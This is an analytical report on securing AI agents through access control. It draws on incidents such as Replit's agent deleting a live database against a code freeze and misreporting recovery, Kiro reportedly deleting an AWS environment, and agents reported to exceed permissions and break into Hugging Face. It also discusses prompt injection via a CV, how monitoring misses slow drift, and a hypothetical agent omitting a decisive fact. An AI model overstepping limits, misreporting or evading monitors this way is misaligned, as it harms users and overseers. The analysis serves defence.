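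The restriction might not have been much of a burden. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to contact unknown servers, and both NIST and the NSA already recommended blocking traffic that an organisation doesn't need. CISA replied that some agencies might find a complete block unworkable, and that imposing specific settings on every agency would be impractical. It had long advised agencies to divide up their internal networks, but had no figures on how many had done so.

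NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) makes a similar argument about a hypothetical compromised supplier. The NSA concedes that a device in a zero-trust network might still download a malicious signed update, but argues that a rule denying connections by default would probably stop the attackers from controlling the device. Nextgov's *NSA Pushes Zero Trust Principles to Help Prevent Sophisticated Hacks* (2021) connected this example to SolarWinds.

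### What Orion could still do

Blocking outgoing connections worked because these attackers had to control their code from outside. The code would still have been running inside Orion, with Orion's rights. If the attackers had built a complete plan into the update, such as waiting until a given date and then disabling every router that Orion managed, the code would have needed no outside connection. Limits on traffic inside the network would not have helped much either, because Orion has to connect to those routers to do its job.

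Only reducing Orion's own rights would have limited damage of this kind. CISA's instructions for rebuilding the servers cover both network traffic and Orion's rights. CISA told owners to block traffic between the part of the network that manages devices and everything outside it. It also told them not to give on-premises Orion servers cloud accounts, to let Orion servers in a cloud monitor only that cloud, and to give service accounts the minimum privilege "whenever possible". An Orion server without a cloud account can't log in directly and read the organisation's cloud email. But in 2020 the attackers reached such email by using their privileges to take over the systems that manage identities, in some cases by compromising a signing key.

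Monitoring software such as SolarWinds Orion needs access to most of the network to be useful. Read-only access would be enough for many monitoring tasks, and an owner could require a second approval before Orion changes a device's settings. These limits would reduce the harm a bad update could do, but they would slow repairs when a network fails at night.

CISA also recommended installing later Orion updates within 48 hours of release. This is sensible because old versions have known flaws, but a second malicious update would have spread just as quickly.

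Security specialists told SC Magazine that blocking outgoing traffic would not have been enough to keep the attackers out. CISA's investigation partly supports them. In some cases the attackers guessed passwords or used badly protected administrator credentials, and some of the organisations CISA was investigating didn't use Orion.

Behaviour analytics did badly against the SolarWinds attack. Wyden asked whether any agency had technology that could detect departures from normal network behaviour, and CISA replied that it knew of no agency or company where such tools would have detected or prevented the incident. CISA had a motive to say so, because Wyden was asking why its own detection system had failed. Still, the campaign had begun by March 2020, and the security company FireEye did not detect an intrusion in its own systems until November. Orion normally contacts many machines with high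 privileges, so such tools probably had little unusual activity to detect.

The firewall remedy is also harder to apply to some AI agents than it was to Orion. An agent that uses a language model hosted by another company has to send text out of the network all day. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls such an agent could hide stolen data in this encrypted traffic, which the firewall has to allow. A headquarters could run the planning agent's model on its own machines and block outgoing connections as CISA described, but it could then use only models that it can host itself.

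### Hardy's compiler

In both cases so far, a check could in principle have found something false, either a token in the wrong hands or code that SolarWinds never meant to ship. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" in which nothing was false. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in SYSX called STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

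A user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

In the notation used earlier, the system evaluated permit(compiler, write, BILL, context) and correctly returned "allow". The user had no right to write to BILL, but the function takes only one subject, which here was the compiler. Checking again would have given the same answer, because the compiler was genuine, nobody had tampered with it, and it was running on the right machine.

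Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output to another directory, but users had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to files in SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the compiler was written, and some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Meanwhile, the system's rules for opening files kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

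Least privilege seems a better answer, but it only limits what a user can trick the compiler into damaging, without preventing the trick. Tymshare could have replaced the compiler's licence for the whole directory with permission to write to STAT alone, which would have protected the billing records. But a user could then name STAT as the output file, and the compiler would destroy its own statistics. Hardy warns his readers not to forget about STAT for this reason.

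Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It writes statistics with the authority of its licence and debugging output with the authority of the user. When it asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two. This protected BILL, because a request to write debugging output there would fail under the user's authority. But other programs needed more than two authorities, some of which had nothing to do with files.

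His solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability, for STAT, and use it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. Someone who can't write to BILL has no capability for it to pass, and giving the compiler the file's name wouldn't help, because the compiler doesn't open files by name.

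This way, the compiler doesn't have to check which files are sensitive or whether the user is malicious, because it uses the user's permission for anything it writes on the user's behalf. The planning agent could work the same way. A staff officer who asks it to change a fuel order would pass along permission to change orders for the officer's own unit, and the agent would use that permission instead of its own permission to write to the whole table. A request to change another unit's order, whether accidental or deliberate, would fail.

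Capabilities also protect users from the program. At Tymshare, the compiler ran with all of its user's authority, so a malicious compiler could have damaged any file the user could change. With capabilities, it could have accessed only the files the user passed to it.

Hardy was not neutral, since he was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system relied on capabilities. He gives no measurements for his claim that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. This is a concern for organisations that already control access by identity, such as those following NIST's design. Permissions that people and programs pass around are also worth stealing, as Drift's customers found, so they need the same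 protection as any other token.

### When the request is hidden in the data

Hardy's user typed a file name into a field meant for file names, but the hostile text in a prompt injection can be in almost anything the agent reads. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the application.

The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models don't allow this separation, because a model receives its operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what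 should come next.

David C therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare's programmers could, with effort, find each place where the compiler opened a file and attach the right authority to it. Nobody can do this inside a language model, because anything it has read may influence anything it does next. If the planning agent writes an unusual order after reading a supplier's note and an officer's request, the operators may not be able to tell which one caused it.

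Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, or searching that text for signs of an attack. David C expects the first two to make attacks harder but not impossible, and he distrusts filters for known phrases because attackers can reword. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but he bases this on how present models work, so a different kind of model could prove him wrong. Until then, he advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text to the agent may be able to use all of its tools, and to put the limits outside the model.

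One rule he recommends is close to Hardy's idea. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. If a fuel supplier can add delivery notes to one of the planning agent's 12 databases, the agent would lose its permission to write orders as soon as it read a note, because the supplier doesn't have that permission.

That would be safe, but the agent could no longer do its job. The headquarters might instead use two agents. The first reads the notes, has no other permissions, and passes on only a quantity and a date, in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. The second writes the orders and never sees the notes. The supplier could still report a false quantity, as suppliers always could, but would find it much harder to make the second agent do something unrelated. This design is harder to apply when the useful part of a note is a paragraph of explanation.

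Li and colleagues study the same problem on shared scientific supercomputers. An agent there inherits all of its user's access, so an agent working on one project can often read data from the user's other projects. If an outsider hijacks the agent, it still passes authentication and authorisation, as the steered planning agent did. Li and colleagues expect it to be hard to detect with behaviour analytics too.

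The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile, based on its current task, that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may move. Software on each machine monitors the agent's actions, and when an action breaks the profile, the system can slow the agent, withdraw its access or stop it. Other researchers have directly tested a similar approach, granting permissions for a single task.

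AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless work they tried. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small set of attacks that the designers chose themselves. The profiles alone detected 75%, and the rest required signatures of known attack patterns, to which David C's objection about rewording applies. Many organisations also lack the necessary view of what their agents do. In a May 2026 survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into the channel through which AI agents act on other systems. Kovalsky cites the survey, which his employer sponsored.

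### The same cases with no outsider

Li and colleagues contrast the hijacked agent with malicious agents, which they think existing authentication and authorisation already block. Those controls do block a malicious agent that lacks valid credentials, but they don't block a misaligned agent that its operators have deployed on purpose.

Some of the remedies in this section would work much better than others against such an agent. If Drift itself had begun exporting its customers' records, through a fault or for aims of its own, Okta's address list would have allowed the requests because they would have come from Drift's servers. A token bound to those servers would also have worked. In the formula, v and a would both have been close to 1, and the customer would have depended on r. Short-lived tokens would have helped only if something outside Drift decided when to renew them.

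With Orion, the firewall helps only if someone outside is sending commands or receiving data. It would not protect against a faulty update that SolarWinds shipped by accident, whereas read-only access to the routers would limit the damage whatever its cause. The rule about dropping privileges has a similar gap, because an agent that reads only its operators' own text keeps all its privileges, even when it goes wrong without outside influence.

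AEGIS's profiles work even when no outsider is involved, because the system stops an agent that opens another project's files, whatever its reason. The same is true of capabilities. A planning agent that holds an officer's permission for one unit's orders can't alter another unit's, although it can still order far too much fuel for the first. But both remedies need someone to define the task or hand over the permission. If the headquarters wants the agent to watch all 12 databases and write orders on its own initiative, it has to give the agent standing capabilities for all 14 pairs, which would limit a misaligned agent no more than an ordinary access list does.

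## Trusted software that did harm without an outsider

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A year later, an AI agent deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In December 2025, another agent interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services, according to press reports that Amazon disputes. In all three cases, the software was genuine and its permissions allowed what it did, and nobody has suggested that an outsider stole a credential or planted an instruction.

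### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a program called the sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block what other programs do. When an ordinary program fails, it usually closes, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the code in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sends small files of rules that tell the sensor which behaviour patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says these files contain configuration data and are "not code or a kernel driver". In July 2024 the company did not release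 these rule files in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the sensor released that February. The new version could inspect named pipes, which are channels that programs on one computer use to exchange data. A definitions file specified 21 inputs for rules about these pipes, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because every such rule that CrowdStrike tested or released had a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read that input.

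On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had approved both rules because it relied on the definitions file, which specified 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Some machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that September, Representative Eric Swalwell mentioned grounded flights, cancelled surgeries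 and disrupted emergency call systems, and cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

Better authentication would not have helped, because the file did come from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike also meant to ship it, unlike the code that attackers added to SolarWinds's validly signed software. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told Congress that the company had used "a longstanding, routine process". Blocking the sensor's connection to CrowdStrike would not have been a good remedy either, because the customer would also have stopped receiving rules about new attacks.

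The Content Validator compared the rules with a written description of the sensor, and the description was wrong. A policy decision point can fail in the same way, because it compares a request with a written policy. If the policy lets the planning agent order 40,000 litres of fuel for a unit that needs 4,000, the request passes.

Because CrowdStrike treated the new file as data rather than code, customers who chose to run an older version of the sensor had less protection than they might have expected. They could still receive the file if their version was 7.11 or later. An inventory of software versions, such as the Pentagon requires, would have looked the same before and after the update.

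### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits how many machines a bad file can reach before anyone notices. CrowdStrike now sends a file of new rules to a small group of machines first, watches how those machines behave, and then either sends it to a larger group or withdraws it.

If the first ring had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, or 85,000, failures would probably have appeared quickly, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it about a named pipe. CrowdStrike could then have stopped the release, and the other 8.4 million machines would have kept running. If the first ring had contained only CrowdStrike's own computers, customers might have lost nothing. One test machine running the current sensor would very likely have been enough to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike had tested earlier rules of this type that way, but it released the July rules partly because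 of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

Staged rollout works without anyone knowing what is wrong with the file or whether its maker meant harm. In effect, it applies assume breach to a trusted supplier, but it depends on the failure showing up early. CrowdStrike had released the February version of the sensor, which contained the mismatch between 20 supplied inputs and 21 expected fields, through its usual stages. The sensor ran normally at every stage because no rule had yet used the 21st field. A misaligned agent that behaved well in a small trial and badly after full deployment would also get through.

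Staging also takes time, and CrowdStrike sends out rules quickly because attackers move quickly. If each of four rings takes two hours, the last customers wait at least six hours for protection against a new attack. Meyers says the new process doesn't compromise that protection, but he gives no figures.

The key agent could also work in stages, revoking 50 certificates, waiting to see whether the affected devices were supposed to lose their connections, and then revoking the other 4,950. Staging is less useful for the planning agent, because a single wrong fuel order can do harm and there may be no similar order to test first.

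These safeguards were not new in 2024. Swalwell pointed out that the security firm Symantec released a faulty update with similar effects in 2007, and afterwards began releasing updates incrementally, added automatic recovery and took code out of the kernel. Since the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft (2025) has required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, and it is moving security products out of the kernel. This limits the sensor's access to the system, so a similar fault would be more likely to stop the sensor than the computer. Companies that sell these products have resisted giving up kernel access entirely, with reason, because a sensor can detect less from outside the kernel.

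 CrowdStrike, for instance, wrote in August 2024 that Windows needed significant further work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. After about nine days, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

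Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in his conversation with the agent. The agent still had permission to change the live database, so if there was an access check, it returned "allow".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the permission was wrong and said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes. At the time, Replit applications used one database for both development and live customer data, so an agent that could experiment on development data could also destroy customer data. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the two might share a database.

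The cause of the agent's decision is much less certain. Many accounts repeat the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when its queries returned no data. This is weak evidence, because the agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the database, and he later recovered it. A language model's explanation of its own action is also generated text and may not describe what caused the action. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a more specific detail from the exchange, that the agent had run a command called "db:push" without asking. Developers commonly use commands of that name to update a database's structure, so the destructive command may have looked routine.

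Within days Replit began to separate development databases from live ones. Replit now states that its agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. This restriction applies the principle of least privilege, and it would have prevented the deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it. When a user publishes a new version of an application, Replit flags any changes to the database's structure that could remove data and asks the user to approve them before it applies the changes. The agent can still propose a change that destroys data, and a user who approves it without reading the warning will lose that data.

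The access policy could also have enforced the freeze. If the context in the permit function had included a freeze field, the decision point could have refused every change until Lemkin lifted the freeze. SaaStr complained that Replit's design made this impossible, and that the new planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the software but not change it, didn't fully solve the problem. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio gave more general advice at an event that MeriTalk covered: "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails". Illumio sells access restrictions, but the Replit case supports his advice.

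A decision point can easily enforce an instruction like "change nothing", but "order a sensible amount of fuel" is harder to turn into a rule.

### Amazon's account of the Kiro interruption

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. Engineers had let it fix a problem without supervision, and it decided to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* notes that the newspaper relied on four sources, including a senior AWS employee.

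Amazon confirmed the interruption but rejected the explanation. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault was a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that AWS grants to a person or program. Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work.

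In its statement, Amazon doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro did, and it doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because Gizmodo says the other reported incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use.

Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which retells the Financial Times' story, says Kiro took on the permissions of the engineer supervising it. Those permissions were reportedly broader than intended, so Kiro's change didn't require the usual approval from several people. Amazon has not published enough to confirm this account, but it is consistent with the company's remark about a misconfigured role.

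Both sides have an interest in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame a setting than the product. The newspaper's sources may have had complaints of their own, because Amazon had set a goal that 80% of its developers use AI coding tools every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and some engineers preferred rival tools.

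### When too much permission is the whole explanation

Amazon's argument is partly right, because Kiro could not have carried out the deletion if the role had not allowed it. But the permission doesn't explain why Kiro chose to do it.

Suppose a company gives its engineers and its coding agents the same overly broad role, and each group carries out 100,000 tasks a year. If the engineers wrongly delete a live system once in 100,000 tasks and the agents once in 1,000, the engineers cause one deletion a year and the agents cause 100. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for Kiro. But because error rates could differ under the same permissions, it isn't enough for Amazon to say that a person could have made the same mistake. Amazon would also have to show that a person was about as likely to make it.

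Fortune (2026), again citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon held a meeting in March about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", some of which involved changes made with AI assistance. Other factors also contributed to the incidents. The meeting makes it harder to accept Amazon's description, quoted by Gizmodo, of AI's involvement as a "coincidence", though it doesn't establish what happened in December.

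Excess permission fully explains why a harmful action was possible if the agent couldn't have done the harm with only the permissions its job needed. In that case, better access control alone would have prevented the harm, even though the agent's judgement was also bad.

Replit's agent easily passes this test. It was developing an application and didn't need to change live customer data, so separating the databases removed the danger without stopping its work. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin similarly concluded that users should be completely sure what data an agent can access.

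Narrower permissions offer only limited protection against failures like CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage. Customers pay CrowdStrike to send new rules to the sensor on their machines, and no permission can allow only correct rules. Moving the sensor out of the kernel would reduce the damage, but a bad rule could still disable the sensor or block legitimate programs.

Whether a correctly configured role would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment depends on whether the repair required permission to delete it, which Amazon hasn't disclosed. If Kiro only needed to change a setting, Amazon's explanation covers the access side of the incident. But engineers sometimes repair cloud systems by deleting and rebuilding them, and if Kiro's job included such repairs, a correctly configured role would also have allowed the deletion. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access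 to live systems. Requiring a second person's approval is a separate remedy from narrowing roles, so its adoption suggests that Amazon did not think narrower roles would be enough, though it may simply have wanted both.

The planning agent fails the test whenever it writes a bad order, because writing orders is its job.

### Behaviour analytics and the problem of rare harm

Zero trust can use behaviour analytics to detect misuse by a subject with valid permissions, and the Pentagon requires its components to install such software. For the planning agent, the software might track for several weeks how many records the agent reads each hour, which databases it consults together, and how large its orders are. It then scores each new action by how unusual it is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software alerts a person or signals the decision point to restrict the agent.

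Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes most alerts false even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The software flags 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones:

- harmful actions flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- harmless actions flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000
- share of alerts that are correct: 8 / 1,008 = about 0.8%

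An analyst would have to examine about 126 alerts to find one harmful action. At ten minutes each, the day's alerts would take 168 hours, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and the software would still miss two harmful actions.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Even with perfect detection, only 10 out of 1,010 alerts would be correct, or about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the software flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, there would be about 10 false alerts a day, and 8 out of 18 alerts would be correct. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more harmful actions through.

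The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats every action separately. When a program copies thousands of records, an analyst can review the resulting alerts as one case. The monitoring software can also watch only the actions that could do serious damage. Suppose 200 of the day's actions are deletions or bulk changes, and 5 of those are harmful. With the same accuracy, the software would produce 4 correct alerts and about 2 false ones, which one person could check in a morning. But the other 5 harmful actions would go unwatched, so somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of action matter, and may leave out something like a fuel order.

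Alerts can also come too late to prevent harm. An alert about a deleted database arrives after the deletion, and CrowdStrike released and withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes. At the event MeriTalk covered, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate argued that people who investigate alerts and intervene by hand may be too slow for AI agents. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch that would isolate an agent when it departs from its normal behaviour.

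At the rates above, a switch that acted on every alert would wrongly cut off an agent about 1,000 times a day, or once every minute and a half. A practical switch would need a much higher threshold, so it would miss more real problems. MeriTalk reports that organisations could keep human oversight for critical systems so that false alarms don't shut them down. That is reasonable, but a slow response could also do the most damage in those systems.

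Agents that exceed their permissions can be easier to detect, because the access system may refuse a request and record the refusal, and a well-configured agent should seldom request anything it isn't allowed to have. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that, in July, agents OpenAI was testing had exceeded their permissions and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent that stays within its permissions produces no refusals, so the software can only check whether the agent is behaving unusually.

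### Harm that looks like ordinary work

The 80% detection rate depends on harmful actions looking different from harmless ones. If they look the same, the software flags both at the same rate, here 1%. It would then catch one harmful action every ten days, among about 10,000 alerts, and a flagged action would be no more likely to be harmful than an unflagged one.

Harmful actions by trusted software rarely look exactly like its normal ones. The faulty CrowdStrike file came from the usual sender through the usual channel, and four earlier releases of rules for the same feature had caused no trouble, but no earlier rule had required a value in the 21st field. Software that tracked every field could have flagged this difference. But new rules are written to look for new things, so such software would probably have flagged many harmless rules too, and CrowdStrike's staff would have had little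 reason to treat this one differently.

Replit's agent had been changing the application for days, and its final command may have been ordinary, but the effect, the loss of every live record, was very unusual. Monitoring that checked the command's effects and paused it before it finished might have saved the database, while monitoring that checked only command names might have missed the problem. At AWS, deleting an environment might have looked alarming or routine, depending on how often the team rebuilt its systems.

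An agent's behavior also changes for legitimate reasons. When the headquarters moves to a new region or the operators install a new language model, the planning agent may suddenly start to work differently. The monitoring software then either raises many false alarms or learns the new pattern as normal. If it keeps learning, an agent that increases its orders by 2% a week would double them in about 35 weeks, and no single week would look odd. A misaligned agent could therefore avoid detection by changing slowly, even if it didn't know the exact threshold.

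A check on the result avoids some of these problems. If a unit has 20 vehicles that each burn 100 litres a week, an order for 40,000 litres is 20 weeks' supply, and a simple rule could hold it for review even if the agent had often placed such orders before. But someone has to supply the figures, and they change when the unit starts to move. During an operation, the planning agent may be the only part of the headquarters that has combined the latest fuel stocks, routes and vehicle numbers. A reviewer would then have to repeat much of its work to know whether the order was wrong.

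## A military planning agent that needs broad access

The Pentagon is already building agents that combine military data in this way. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. It has explained what the agents are for and who will make the final decisions, but has said very little about what the agents may access.

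### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Department of War (2026) lists Agent Network as one of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy of January 2026. The department says the agents will support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with Pacific, Southern and European Command. The contractors are Palantir, which makes the data platform Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents. MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Later, units are supposed to get agents from a common network instead of building their own.

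Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users, and by September it had over 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Stanley's testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), also says his office was helping to fund a tool that Pacific Command uses to make decisions about supplies and risk. The hypothetical planning agent is therefore close to something the department is paying for.

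The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and Stanley says it keeps human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The department also promises rigorous testing, but it did not say in its announcement which databases the agents may read, whether they can write to any system, or whether each agent has its own identity or borrows the permissions of the person using it. The department may have good reasons for secrecy, since a list of the databases would help an enemy decide which ones to corrupt. Without these details, though, outsiders can't tell whether the agents follow the department's own rules for non-person entities.

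Army Cyber Command has disclosed somewhat more about its agents. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said in October that his staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone, and that for now a person checks all of its work.

Officials disagree about whether people can sustain this oversight. At another October event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, but Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have the staff for it, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). The number of agents supports Rojas's view. Stanley counted more than 60,000 deployed through GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and an unnamed Pentagon source said more than 100,000 were built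 in five weeks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). Most of these agents probably do minor office work. Still, an intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme thought that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

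### What the access check limits

The planning agent can read 12 databases and write to 2. Suppose the 12 include fuel stocks, vehicle condition, weather, threat reports and the engineers' records of roads and bridges. The agent writes draft orders to the supply-order table and writes an options paper that the duty officer reads before deciding.

Suppose also that the headquarters has configured everything carefully. Only the officer can release an order. The agent has its own identity instead of a user's, and the gateways only allow connections to named data sources. Vendors recommended both measures at a December event covered in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*.

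| What the agent tries to do | What the access check does |
|---|---|
| Read one of its 12 databases | Allows and logs it |
| Read a thirteenth database | Refuses |
| Draft an order or write the options paper | Allows and logs it |
| Release an order, or send a plan outside the network | Refuses |
| Leave a fact out of the options paper | Nothing |
| Rank one option above another | Nothing |
| Recommend an option | Nothing |

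The refusals hold no matter how the agent goes wrong, but the last three rows involve no request to refuse. The agent chooses what to include after reading the databases and before writing the paper, and the decision point checks only the reading and the writing.

### A misleading plan from permitted reads

A unit at the front has enough fuel for 20 hours, and the officer has to send it a convoy of tankers. The coast road takes 9 hours and the mountain road takes 14. From the threat reports, the agent estimates that the convoy would lose one tanker on average on the coast road and 0.2 on the mountain road. It gives each route a score, and the lower score is better:

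score = hours + k × expected tankers lost

Here k is the number of hours of delay that the agent treats as equal to one lost tanker. If k is 5, the coast road scores 14 and the mountain road 15, so the agent recommends the coast. If k is 10, the scores are 19 and 16, and it recommends the mountains. The ranking changes at k = 6.25. Even if all the travel times and loss estimates are right, the agent can still get either recommendation by choosing k.

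An officer who sees k can disagree with it, but an agent built on a language model may have no explicit k. Its preference may show only in which route it describes first and how favourably it describes each one. The problem grows as agents consider more options. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, write that agents from their company, Scale AI, will run thousands of simulations overnight to test possible plans. No officer could read them all in the morning, so the agent's selection would largely determine what the officer considers.

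Suppose the engineers recorded last night that a flood had damaged a bridge on the coast road and reduced its weight limit to 30 tonnes. A loaded tanker weighs 38 tonnes. The agent reads this record but leaves it out of the paper, and the officer approves the coast road. The convoy reaches the bridge after 5 hours and has to turn round, then drives 5 hours back and 14 hours over the mountains. The fuel arrives after 24 hours, 4 hours after the unit runs out. If the officer had known about the bridge, the convoy would have taken the mountain road from the start and arrived with 6 hours to spare.

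The access system worked correctly throughout. It let the agent read the bridge record and write the paper, both part of its job. It let the officer release the order because she was who she claimed to be and had the authority. The agent could not have released the order itself, but it didn't need to, because the officer, like Hardy's compiler, used her own authority to do something she would not have chosen to do.

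There could be an innocent reason for the omission. A short paper has to leave out most of what the agent has read, and the engineers might have filed the bridge under an old road number. There is also a more general reason to expect mistakes. Defense One reports that Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that current language models can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text they produce, so they will fail at tasks that need more. His argument applies less to agents that can pass calculations to ordinary software, and an officer can't use it to identify which plans are wrong. A planted instruction or a misaligned agent could also produce the same omission, and the paper would look the same to her.

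The US military already uses summaries of this kind. During the 2026 war with Iran, staff at Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that gives the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) said the work used to occupy four or five people for hours. Nobody has independently verified the saving. If it is real, it comes partly from no one having to read the underlying records, so there may be no one to notice if the summary leaves something out.

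Other tools at the command filled gaps in its fuel data with estimates. This may be useful, but both the officer and any planner that uses such data need to know which figures are measured and which are estimated.

Zero trust helps somewhat after the event. The logs would show that the agent had opened the bridge record, so an investigator could work out that the agent left out a fact available to it. This depends on good logs. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency found that 44% of the organisations it surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents do, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*.

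The headquarters could also add a gateway rule that rejects any options paper without the current load limit of every bridge on each route. That would have prevented this failure, but somebody has to think of each such fact in advance. The rule would not have helped if the decisive fact had been that the only mechanic for these tankers was on leave.

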